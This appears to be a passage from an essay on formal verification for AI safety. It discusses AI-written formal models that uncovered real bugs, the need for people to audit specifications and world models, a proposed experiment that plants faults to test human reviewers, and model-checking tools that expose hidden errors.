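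Formalising a program can be worth the effort even when nobody has verified the specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, report that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of Anthropic's software tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. The bugs were real whether or not the model was complete. A claim that no bugs remain would need much stronger support, because it depends on everything the model left out.

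### What people have to read

Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents proving textbook algorithms correct, similarly identifies the review of specifications as a key challenge, because a proof's value depends on the property it establishes.

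In the proofs about libraries, the verifier checks the code, so a reviewer only has to read the specification. In guaranteed safe AI, someone also has to read the world model's program, because the world model is one of the proof's assumptions. A ten-line program takes a minute to read, but PoE-World's model of a single Atari game has over 4,000 lines.

There is little direct evidence on how many faults people find when they read generated world models, although the audited level in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the operator's role in Saccon and colleagues' system both depend on people finding them. The finding that language models missed a quarter of faulty Verus specifications is at best a rough guide to how many faults human reviewers would miss. Researchers could measure this fairly simply by planting known faults in generated programs, as Xu and colleagues did to test statistical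 diagnostics, and counting the faults that reviewers find.

Such an experiment should treat wrong rules and missing rules separately. A reader who knows Minigrid can spot a rule that wrongly lets the agent open a door with a ball. A missing rule isn't in the program to be spotted, so the reader has to think of it independently. Someone who wrote an incomplete description of a game may overlook the same gap in the program.

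Software can help reviewers by showing them what a program implies as well as its text. Ammann's programme is funding tools that bring out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the corridor example, an engineer might not notice anything odd in the table of probabilities. But if the specification allows a fall in at most 20% of deliveries, the model checker reports a violation and shows that it occurs when the robot walks slowly all the way. An engineer who knows that this robot is safer at low speed would see that the model is wrong, and could trace the error to the 0.80 chance that a slow step leaves the robot in the corridor.
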